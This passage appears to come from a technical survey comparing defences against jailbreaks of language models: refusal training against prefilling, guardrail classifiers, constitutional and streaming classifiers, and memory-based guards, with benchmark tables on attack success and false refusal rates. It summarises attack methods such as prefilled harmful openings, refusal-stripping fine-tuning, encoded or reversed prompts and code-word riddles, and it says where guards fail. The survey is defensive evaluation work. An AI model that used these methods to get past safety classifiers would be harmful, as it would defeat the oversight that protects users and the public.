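Developers can train against prefilling by showing the model harmful openings followed by refusals. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the loss

L = α E[ −log p(r | x, h≤k) ] + (1 − α) E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

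In the first term, x is a harmful request, h≤k is the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is the refusal that should follow. The second term helps preserve the model's general abilities. In it, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100. Before this training, prefilled openings of 10, 20 and 40 tokens succeeded 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 0.6% of the time at all three lengths.

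All three test lengths fall within the range used in training. Zhang and colleagues tried much longer openings on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had also learned to refuse mid-answer. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark. The original model refused almost none, so the training helped considerably, but the remaining failures suggest that it moves the weak point further into the answer without removing it.

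The newest measurements, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), compare standard DPO with a version that orders the training in stages. On 200 rejected responses, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The effect extends well beyond the opening of the response, but the measurements stop at token 128, so it is unclear what would happen after a 500-token prefill.

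A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. Zhang and colleagues interrupted answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. This made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of several open models at the inserted marker, and it separated harmful from benign answers with more than 99.5% validation accuracy. The model therefore seems to continue mainly because its information about the harm has little influence on the next token, rather than because it lacks that information.

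### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes after its developer has finished safety training. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo that training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

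Much of the damage again comes from changes to the first few tokens. The safety-trained model gave harmful openings a very low probability, so these tokens produced the largest losses and the strongest updates. Once such openings became likely, the rest of the answer needed less change. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the probabilities of the first tokens change, and found that it made refusals more durable.

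Fine-tuning has also removed refusals from a commercial model more recent than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to obtain long harmful answers for their prefilling tests. The fine-tuned model complied with every harmful request they took from four benchmarks, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

Earlier studies cited by Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is benign and the user intends no harm. A separate guard avoids this problem because fine-tuning the protected model does not change the guard's weights.

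### Scores and thresholds

A guardrail classifier calculates p(unsafe | text), its estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system blocks the text. Suppose a classifier gives five harmful prompts scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, and five benign prompts scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The threshold then determines both error rates:

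| Threshold | Harmful prompts admitted | Benign prompts refused | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% | 40% |

A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. To reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, developers need a classifier that separates the scores of attacks from those of innocent requests more clearly.

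Developers can choose a threshold by first deciding how many false refusals they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried different combinations of thresholds for two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreaks within several limits on false refusals. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. An earlier prototype, designed to prioritise robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

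A system can also examine borderline requests more closely. SafeThinker calculates a probability that a request is harmful and a probability that it is safe, and treats the request as uncertain if the two differ by no more than δ. For example, if they add up to 1 and δ is 0.4, a request with a harm probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is uncertain. The system refuses requests that are clearly harmful and sends those that look benign to the model trained to refuse mid-answer. For uncertain requests, it compares the next-token probabilities of the original and retrained models, and uses the retrained model's choice of token when the two sets of probabilities differ strongly.

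This routing had mixed effects. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the complete system let through between 3.3% and 5.5% of prefilling attacks, compared with 0.6% for the retrained model alone. Fang and colleagues found that their first check often misclassified prefilling attacks as benign requests. But the complete system blocked every attempt with DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, while the retrained model alone let through 6.6%.

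### Checking prompts and answers

An input classifier reads the prompt before the protected model runs, and an output classifier reads the answer. The two can classify the same conversation differently. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is acceptable, but the answer "Go to the zoo, steal one" counts as criminal planning. A jailbreak prompt can similarly hide its purpose but produce a plainly harmful answer.

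An output classifier that waits for the whole answer either delays the reply or flags text that the user has already read. A streaming classifier scores the answer as the protected model writes it, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. Classifiers also differ in how much of a conversation they consider. *SoK* distinguishes guards that judge a single prompt or response from session-level guards, which use the whole conversation and are designed to catch attackers who spread a request over several harmless-looking messages.

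Sharma and colleagues measured the effects of input and output checks on a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack their system. A version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and a streaming output classifier to 0.5%. Safety training made so little difference partly because the attackers had written their prompts against a model that already had it. They had also often changed the meaning of the questions to avoid detection, which is probably why even the model without safety training gave few answers that counted as harmful.

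### Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that Inan and colleagues fine-tuned to classify conversations. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category that the text violates. The classifier's score comes from the probability of the answer's first token. Meta's red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers used three quarters of them for training.

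Operators can change Llama Guard's policy by editing the list of categories. To train the model to follow the list, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". The model therefore had to learn that a question about illegal weapons is unsafe only if the list includes that category. Operators can also add two to four examples for each category. As with In-Context Defense, every request gets the same examples, so adding them does not make Llama Guard a memory-based defence.

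Rao and colleagues found that such guards performed poorly on disguised requests. On their test set, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 85.6% for direct prompts but only 46.1% for adversarial ones. (This is the standard F1, not the version Choi and colleagues use.) Their own guard, WildGuard, scored 91.7% on direct prompts and 85.5% on adversarial ones. It is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The third label helps developers measure false refusals. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and an unnecessary refusal are both harmless, so a harm score does not distinguish them.

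WildGuard's training data contains 86,759 examples. To create disguised prompts, the researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations and combined two to seven of them in each prompt. They disguised benign requests in the same way so that the guard would not learn to treat the disguise itself as proof of harm. Training without the synthetic adversarial examples lowered WildGuard's F1 on adversarial prompts from 85.5% to 77.1%. Human annotators of the test set reached only moderate agreement on whether prompts and responses were harmful.

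The Tulu-2 experiment is a rare comparison of training the protected model with adding a guard. When WildGuard checked the prompts and answers of the original Tulu-2, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.4% and the false refusal rate (FRR) was 0.4%. With safety training alone, the rates were 2.3% and 1.2%. These results are practically the same, since the difference in false refusals is two prompts out of 250. Using both methods lowered the ASR to 0.7% but raised the FRR to 1.7%. WildGuard's training data used the same technique for generating jailbreaks as the test set, so both defences faced familiar kinds of attack.

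GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. To train it, Liu, Gao and colleagues (*GuardReasoner*, 2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples and had it write the steps leading to each correct label. They fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on the results. They then had each model judge the same example several times to find hard examples, which it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They applied DPO to these, with a correct piece of reasoning as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. They gave more weight to examples that the model got wrong more often. Developers also use the DPO loss for safety training, but here it changes the guard rather than the protected model.

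On six tests of prompt classification, the largest GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 78.0% for WildGuard and 68.5% for Llama Guard 3. The contribution of reasoning to this lead is hard to isolate. GuardReasoner's whole lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, the largest test and therefore the one with the most weight in the average. GuardReasoner had trained on other examples from ToxicChat, which does not appear among WildGuard's training sources. On HarmBench, GuardReasoner scored 91.9%, below WildGuard's 98.9%.

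Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train guards to reason. *RSafe* (2025) presents a guard that reasons about a text under a given safety policy before it decides. This is meant to help the guard handle kinds of harm that its training did not cover.

### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

Llama Guard and WildGuard both needed large sets of labelled text. Sharma and colleagues instead start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use language models to generate the training data. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products, and gives the classifier examples of content it should allow.

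A model with no safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then vary the data by translating and rewording the texts and applying known jailbreaks to them. They also have a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known ones. They add ordinary requests and answers so that the classifiers do not flag too many harmless texts.

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts. The streaming output classifier has an additional component that produces a harm score after every token. Its loss for an answer with T tokens, t₁ to t_T, is

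L = λ L_NTP(t₁:T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁:T′)), summed over T′ from 1 to T

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After each token T′, the classifier uses the answer so far to estimate the probability that y is 1. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is large when that estimate is far from the label. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It helps keep the language model from drifting during training, and λ sets its weight.

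In use, a single high score ends the answer, even if later scores would have been low. Training therefore gradually shifts to using the highest score so far. If the scores after the first three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, training eventually treats them as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. A brief false alarm in a harmless answer is then penalised at every later token as well.

The constitution makes the intended policy easy to read and revise, but the classifiers do not take it as input when they classify a request. A new rule takes effect only after the developers generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

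### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Anthropic's first classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, so they could miss attacks that look harmless in the prompt or the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. One scatters pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. The other makes the model answer in code words. In the paper's example, a riddle calls hydrochloric acid "winter's breath" and its ingredients "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". An output classifier receives only the answer, which looks like a fanciful recipe.

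The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. Because checking every exchange this way is expensive, the final system begins with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. The probe uses activations that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. At token t, it calculates

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is a list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are numbers learned in training. MAAG also classifies activations, but it compares them with stored examples, whereas the probe's knowledge sits in W and b. Like MAAG's banks, the probe is tied to one protected model.

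Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple loss would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight favours high scores. If τ is 1 and an exchange has averaged scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last position receives almost 99% of the weight. The harmless opening therefore has little effect on training, while the loss heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

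In use, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, for example, the result is −0.25, so the second check can cancel an alarm from the first. A false alarm from the probe uses extra computation but does not by itself produce a refusal, so the developers can set the probe's threshold low. The threshold needs to be low because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. In a test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

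Cunningham and colleagues report that this system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In their December 2025 "shadow deployment", a trial in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these may have been real attacks, so it would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

According to the same paper, OpenAI's 2025 documents describe a similar arrangement. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, rather than looking for signs of harm as Anthropic's probe does. A second classifier, which needs more computation, then examines only the biology conversations. Anthropic trained and tested its classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results do not show how well they would stop requests for help with fraud or burglary.

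## Results against published jailbreaks

Choi and colleagues tested MEMBRANE alongside three guardrail classifiers: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. They froze MEMBRANE's memory during the test and used the classifiers with their released weights. They did not retrain the protected model either, so the experiment compares MEMBRANE with classifiers but not with safety training.

The researchers built MEMBRANE's store from 80 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and tested on the other 320, with a benign counterpart for each. Qwen3-8B was both the protected model and the model inside MEMBRANE's guard. The attacker, the much larger Qwen3-235B, rewrote each request until the target's answer scored high enough for harmfulness or the attempts ran out, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version.

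The six attacks tested were PAIR, ReNeLLM, TAP, PAP, FlipAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo. TAP extends PAIR's rewriting by following several branches at once and dropping those that go off topic. PAP rewrites the request with 40 persuasion techniques and keeps the best result. FlipAttack reverses characters or words and tells the model to decode them. AutoDAN-Turbo stores strategies that worked before and retrieves them for new requests, so the attacker has a memory too.

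Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then F1, both in per cent. An attack counts as successful here if the guard admits the harmful prompt.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | MEMBRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 41.6 / 72.8 | 28.4 / 78.9 | 21.3 / 85.3 | 16.0 / 89.5 |
| PAP | 46.9 / 68.5 | 32.8 / 76.1 | 30.9 / 79.3 | 22.3 / 85.0 |
| TAP | 45.3 / 69.8 | 25.0 / 80.9 | 29.1 / 80.5 | 8.2 / 93.4 |
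| ReNeLLM | 28.8 / 82.0 | 50.3 / 63.5 | 60.6 / 55.3 | 0.3 / 97.8 |
| FlipAttack | 45.0 / 70.1 | 35.3 / 74.5 | 7.8 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 98.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67.2 / 49.0 | 31.6 / 77.0 | 19.1 / 86.5 | 20.5 / 87.4 |
| False refusal rate | 3.4 | 11.9–12.2 | 6.9–7.2 | 2.9–6.1 |

MEMBRANE had the highest F1 under every attack, and its average of 91.9% was 12 points above GuardReasoner's. More than half of that lead comes from the ReNeLLM attack, which got past GuardReasoner 60.6% of the time. Without that attack, the average lead is about 6 points.

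GuardReasoner and MEMBRANE nearly tied under AutoDAN-Turbo. GuardReasoner let through about 61 of the 320 harmful prompts and MEMBRANE about 66, but GuardReasoner refused 23 benign prompts and MEMBRANE 9. The 0.9-point difference in F1 is about as large as the variation between MEMBRANE's own runs. The gap under PAIR is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for ASR overlap (12.4% to 20.5% for MEMBRANE and 17.1% to 26.1% for GuardReasoner). The 0.0% under FlipAttack is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

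MEMBRANE also had an advantage over the classifiers because the researchers had built its store from 80 requests disguised with the same six attacks used in the test. Only the underlying requests were new. In a separate experiment, they built a smaller store from 28 harmful requests and their counterparts, leaving out whichever attack they were about to test. With the memory still frozen, F1 was 69.0% on PAP, 79.6% on AutoDAN-Turbo and 89.7% on FlipAttack, all below GuardReasoner's scores in the table. MEMBRANE stayed ahead on the other three attacks. The smaller store may explain part of the drop, but much of MEMBRANE's advantage on some attacks seems to depend on having examples of them in its store.

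RAD, an earlier memory-based guard, built its store from the same 80 requests but averaged an F1 of only 76.0%, below GuardReasoner's 79.9%, so practice on those requests does not by itself explain MEMBRANE's result. RAD scored 92.6% against ReNeLLM, whose prompts share a few recognisable wrappers, but only 55.8% against AutoDAN-Turbo, which mixes many techniques. The experiment is therefore good evidence for MEMBRANE's design but much weaker evidence for memory-based defences in general.

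It is also unclear whether every guard faced identical prompts. Choi and colleagues used the same attacker and scorer throughout, but in describing a follow-up test of Llama Guard 3, they mention attack prompts generated separately for each guard. Different prompts are unlikely to account for the 60-point gap on ReNeLLM, but they could affect the closer results.

### Harmful tasks for agents

Choi and colleagues ran the same six attacks on AgentHarm, using 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign ones. They built the store from another 32 harmful tasks and their benign counterparts. The version they used scores whether the agent describes how it would carry out a task, so these results don't show how often an agent would complete one with real tools.

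The test compared MEMBRANE with TrustAgent and ShieldAgent, which apply fixed written policies, and with GuardAgent and AGrail, which are memory-based. It included no guardrail classifiers. The results below are for PAP, the attack against which MEMBRANE performed worst.

| Guard | ASR | FRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| TrustAgent | 5.7% | 85.2% | 25.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 30.1% | 54.0% | 55.5% |
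| GuardAgent | 35.8% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AGrail | 55.7% | 29.0% | 54.6% |
| MEMBRANE | 53.2% | 14.0% | 60.5% |

MEMBRANE had the best F1 but admitted 53.2% of the 176 harmful tasks. It admitted 44.3% under PAIR and 42.8% under AutoDAN-Turbo. The rates were far lower under FlipAttack (0.9%) and ReNeLLM (11.9%), which leave visible traces in the prompt. By contrast, a persuasive request for an agent to email a list of people may look like ordinary office work.

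Across all six attacks, every defence with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than MEMBRANE refused at least 52% of benign tasks. AGrail had a lower false refusal rate (FRR), between 28% and 32%, but let through more harmful tasks than MEMBRANE under every attack.

ASR counts all admitted tasks equally, whether or not the agent's answer is useful to the attacker. AgentHarm also grades each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully it carries out the harmful task. Under PAIR, MEMBRANE cut ASR by more than half but lowered the average harm score only from 21.2 to 17.1. The tasks it admitted averaged 38.7, well above the unguarded agent's average, so the agent may have handled many of the blocked tasks poorly even without MEMBRANE. ShieldAgent lowered the average to 4.0 but refused 52.8% of benign tasks.

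MEMBRANE did much better on harmful tasks with no jailbreak applied, cutting the harm score from 47.1 to 7.4 while refusing only 5.3% of benign tasks. Without the guard, the agent's harm score was more than twice as high on these plain requests as under PAIR. A jailbreak can therefore overcome a refusal and still make the answer less useful to the attacker.

### How much depends on the model

Choi and colleagues repeated both tests with four other open models. They describe this as changing the protected model, but they seem to have changed the model inside the guard as well. They left commercial models out of the guarded runs because MEMBRANE's components needed features those services did not provide.

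The table shows ASR on HarmBench under AutoDAN-Turbo and MEMBRANE's average F1 across the six attacks.

| Model | ASR with no guard | ASR with MEMBRANE | Average F1 with MEMBRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 85.0% | 65.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.4% | 20.5% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 85.3% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 8.8% | 94.3% |

With Qwen3-4B, the memory barely helped against AutoDAN-Turbo. Measured ASR rose from 80.3% to 85.0%, probably because the two conditions were scored differently. With no guard, a judge model scores the response, whereas with MEMBRANE every admitted prompt counts as a success, including any that Qwen3-4B would have refused.

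MEMBRANE's lead over trained guards depends on the model that reads its entries, and that model's size is not the only factor. OLMo-3-7B and Nemotron-Nano-9B are close in size to Qwen3-8B, yet their average F1 was about 17 points lower. They did no better than WildGuard's 75.2% average in the main test, though the models faced different attack prompts, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

The low rate of false refusals on AgentHarm did not carry over to the other models either. With Qwen3-8B, MEMBRANE refused between 7% and 14% of benign tasks. With the other four models, it refused between 20% and 48% in all but one of the 24 combinations of model and attack. Qwen3-32B, which had the best results on HarmBench, refused at least 35% of benign tasks under every attack. The results do not explain why the system works so much better on AgentHarm with Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers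 used for their main experiments.

The researchers also ran two commercial models with no added guard. On HarmBench, GPT-5-Mini had a higher F1 under all six attacks than Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE. The gap was about one point for ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, nearly ten for PAP (94.7% against 85.0%) and nearly eleven for AutoDAN-Turbo (98.1% against 87.4%). GPT-5-Mini also beat Qwen3-32B with MEMBRANE under every attack. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, however, beat Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE only under PAP, and ReNeLLM succeeded against it 52.5% of the time.

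This suggests that a well-trained model may need no added guard to match a weaker model that has one. The comparison is not a controlled test of safety training, because GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-8B differ in much more than their training to refuse. One may be better at recognising disguised requests, and the commercial service behind GPT-5-Mini may have filters that outsiders can't see. The prompts differed too, because the attacker adapted them to each target's replies.

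The scoring also favours GPT-5-Mini, because MEMBRANE got no credit for an admitted prompt that Qwen3-8B would have refused. Qwen3-8B refuses few attacked prompts, so this probably disadvantages MEMBRANE by a few points at most. The choice of judge may matter more. When the researchers had a second judge rescore the unguarded Qwen3-8B's responses on HarmBench, the ASR rose by 10.4 points, mainly because that judge counted more encoded answers as compliance. A much smaller shift would reverse the one-point gap on FlipAttack.

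A controlled test would give one copy of a model further safety training and another a memory-based guard, then compare their final responses to the same prompts. Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on Tulu-2, comparing safety training with WildGuard, and found nearly equal results. Choi and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for MEMBRANE.

On AgentHarm, by contrast, Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE had a higher F1 than GPT-5-Mini under all six attacks. GPT-5-Mini admitted between 47.7% and 65.1% of harmful tasks, so its resistance to harmful questions evidently did not extend to harmful agent tasks. Scoring is less of a problem on this benchmark because a judge also checks the agent's response whenever MEMBRANE admits a task.

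### False refusals on harder benign prompts

Choi and colleagues ran the same guards, without jailbreaks, on harmless prompts that look dangerous, taken from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. XSTest also contains 200 plainly harmful prompts, which show whether a guard avoids false refusals merely by letting everything through.

| Guard | FRR on XSTest | Harmful XSTest prompts blocked | FRR on OR-Bench-Hard |
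|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no memory | 16.0% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| MEMBRANE | 9.1% | 89.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 91.0% | 73.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 5.6% | 96.5% | 72.2% |

No guard is best in every column. WildGuard had the fewest false refusals on XSTest and the most on OR-Bench-Hard. GuardReasoner blocked more harmful prompts than any other guard but refused nearly three quarters of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Llama Guard 3 had the fewest false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, though it missed 18% of plainly harmful requests. In the jailbreak test, it had the lowest F1 of the four guards under every attack except ReNeLLM.

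MEMBRANE was not the best in any column. On XSTest, both WildGuard and GuardReasoner refused fewer benign prompts and blocked more harmful ones than MEMBRANE. Its main advantage in this test was over the same guard without a memory, which blocked just as many harmful prompts but made many more false refusals. MEMBRANE outperforms the classifiers only when attackers disguise their requests. An operator whose users mostly ask direct questions about sensitive subjects, such as medicines or security, could reasonably prefer Llama Guard 3.

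### SafetyMem's near-zero attack rates

Wang and colleagues report the lowest ASRs for any memory-based defence. They tested SafetyMem on six models against five kinds of attack, using requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The average ASR was between 0.02% and 0.03% for every model. For LLaMA3-8B, it fell from 22.85% with no defence to 0.02% with SafetyMem.

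These rates are too small for the benchmarks to measure. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests and AdvBench has 520. With one attempt at each of the 920 requests, the lowest possible ASR above zero is 0.11%, five times the reported average. Averaging over five attacks does not explain such low rates, because Wang and colleagues also report a rate above zero for each attack separately, including 0.01% for PAIR on LLaMA3-8B. One success would round to 0.01% only if there were at least 6,667 attempts.

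The researchers may have made many attempts at each request, but they do not state the number of test prompts for each attack, so the safest reading is that successes were very rare. Even if all 920 attempts had failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, since a rate of that size would produce no successes about one time in twenty. A test of 920 attempts would also be far too small to detect the differences between SafetyMem and its closest rivals, such as G4D, a defence in which several model-based agents analyse each request, which had an ASR of 0.14% with LLaMA3-8B.

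A harder and more informative test used 483 disguised prompts and 210 benign ones, all drawn from WildJailbreak. The researchers also used these prompts to test SafetyMem's separate parts. Across the five models tested, between 84% and 89% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 10% to 18% with SafetyMem and 39% to 49% with the best rival defence. A sample of 483 prompts is enough to establish a difference this large.

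SafetyMem also lowered the false refusal rate for four of the five models, including a drop from 21.1% to 12.6% with LLaMA3-8B. A filter that only blocks or admits prompts could not do this, because the protected model would still refuse whatever it refused before. The analysis may also guide the protected model's answer, as the paper's introduction suggests, but the researchers do not explain the improvement. The benign prompts used to refine SafetyMem's rules also came from WildJailbreak, so the style of the test prompts may have been familiar. On OR-Bench, which comes from a different source, SafetyMem again refused fewer harmless prompts than all six rivals, though its refusal rate ranged from 3.1% with GPT-4o to 34.6% with Qwen2.5-7B.

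None of those six rivals is a guardrail classifier or a model that the researchers had given further safety training. One paraphrases the user's prompt, and SmoothLLM tries several slightly corrupted copies of it. Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense add fixed instructions or examples. Intention Analysis asks the model to work out what the user wants before it answers, and G4D uses its group of agents. The study uses Llama Guard 3 only to judge whether responses are harmful. The results therefore support SafetyMem over other ways of prompting a model, but they don't show how it compares with safety training or guardrail classifiers.

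### MAAG against Llama Guard

Leng and colleagues compared MAAG, the system that stores activations, with the guardrail classifiers Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial content filter. They used six attacks on five open models, with 850 harmful prompts per attack, and retrained neither the classifiers nor the protected models. They do not say whether MAAG's memory kept learning during the test, so the defences compared may not all have been fixed.

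The next table gives the share of attacks that each guard detected. The "Zulu" columns cover an attack that translates the request into Zulu. Llama Guard's results vary between rows because the researchers generated separate attack prompts for each protected model.

| Protected model | Llama Guard, average | MAAG, average | Llama Guard, Zulu | MAAG, Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 93% | 58% | 92% |
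| Vicuna-7B | 68% | 79% | 55% | 19% |
| Vicuna-13B | 69% | 92% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama2-7B | 44% | 70% | 35% | 19% |
| Llama3-8B | 52% | 83% | 38% | 32% |

MAAG had a higher average detection rate than Llama Guard with all five models, although Llama Guard detected more of the Zulu attacks with three of them. The Moderation API caught no more than 13% of any attack. Leng and colleagues report 98% detection accuracy in their abstract, but MAAG's average across the table is 83%.

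The comparison appears to include no benign prompts. If every prompt in a test is harmful, a guard can make no false alarms, so its precision is 1 and its recall equals its accuracy. The usual formula for F1 then becomes

F1 = 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy)

Nearly all the published scores for MAAG and Llama Guard fit this formula. For example, MAAG's accuracy of 0.32 on the Zulu attack with Llama3-8B gives an F1 of 0.48, as reported. A guard that blocked everything would therefore have scored 100%. Leng and colleagues also tested MAAG on datasets that include benign prompts and reported few false alarms, but the detailed results for those datasets cover only MAAG.

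The memory may not be responsible for MAAG's lead either. The two agents that check the result of the memory lookup run on GPT-4o mini. When the researchers removed the lookup, with Llama2-7B as the protected model, detection of PAIR fell from 76% to 57%, but detection of Base64, which encodes the request as a string of letters and numbers, rose from 60% to 88%. DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking parts, also became easier to detect. Across all six attacks, average detection was 70.8% without the lookup and 69.5% with it. The memory alone averaged 50% and missed every Base64 attack. Much of MAAG's advantage over Llama Guard could therefore come from using a stronger model to inspect a draft answer.

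### Safety Context Retrieval

Chen and colleagues tested Safety Context Retrieval on three small open models. With a store of plainly worded requests and refusals, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34.9% to 2.5% against GCG-T, which adds a string of characters to the request, and from 29.8% to 10.1% against TAP. For another three attacks, the store also held examples of the attack. ASR then fell to zero for translation into Marathi, from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, and from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key.

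Safety Context Retrieval's advantage over In-Context Defense was sometimes small. Under PAIR, its average ASR was 15.9%, compared with 21.5% for In-Context Defense. With the Qwen model, the figures were 19.2% and 20.2%. The store contained no examples of PAIR, so the search could match the subject of a request but not the way PAIR disguised it.

In these tests, Chen and colleagues compared their system only with In-Context Defense and Self-Reminder. They write that it is more robust than the fine-tuning method Rapid Response, but they give no results for that method. The experiments therefore do not compare the system with safety training or any guardrail classifier.

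Ranking the memory-based systems by their reported ASRs would also be misleading, because the attacks were not equally successful against the undefended models in each study. Under PAIR, Safety Context Retrieval's average ASR was 15.9% and MEMBRANE's was 16.0%. Without a defence, PAIR succeeded 33.3% of the time against Chen and colleagues' models, compared with 91.9% against Qwen3-8B in the MEMBRANE study. Safety Context Retrieval therefore cut PAIR's success rate by roughly half, while MEMBRANE cut it by more than four-fifths.

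## How each defence adapts to a new attack

The main argument for memory-based defences is that they can adapt to a new attack without retraining. Choi and colleagues point out that a memory write takes a single model call between requests, while a fine-tuned guard needs training, testing and redeployment. They add that a new entry affects only the requests for which the system retrieves it, whereas fine-tuning can change the guard's decisions on any other request. An operator can also read a bad entry and delete it.

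A defence should adapt quickly to a new attack and need few examples of it. It should also stop variants that differ from those examples, keep allowing benign requests, and still recognise older attacks.

Memory-based defences can adapt faster than a guard that must be retrained, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. MEMBRANE uses each new entry as soon as its validator accepts it. However, the "single call" doesn't include the work of judging that something went wrong and choosing what to do about it, which a model also has to do. Much of the delay in retraining comes from testing the new guard before release, and a careful operator would test new memory entries too. SafetyMem already tests its revised rules by rerunning them on related cases.

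### Five defences learning from the same attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of ways to update a defence. They gave five defences the same successful attacks and measured how well each one stopped new attacks of the same kind. They fine-tuned only a separate guard, Llama Guard 2, and did not retrain the protected models, which were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

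The attacks used six strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, ciphers, Crescendo (which leads a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns) and many-shot jailbreaking (which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying). Each defence received between 1 and 25 examples per strategy.

A defence can learn little from one example, so the researchers used a technique they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, summarised the strategy behind an observed attack and applied it to other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, which all five defences could use.

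| Defence | Use of the attacks and variants | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|
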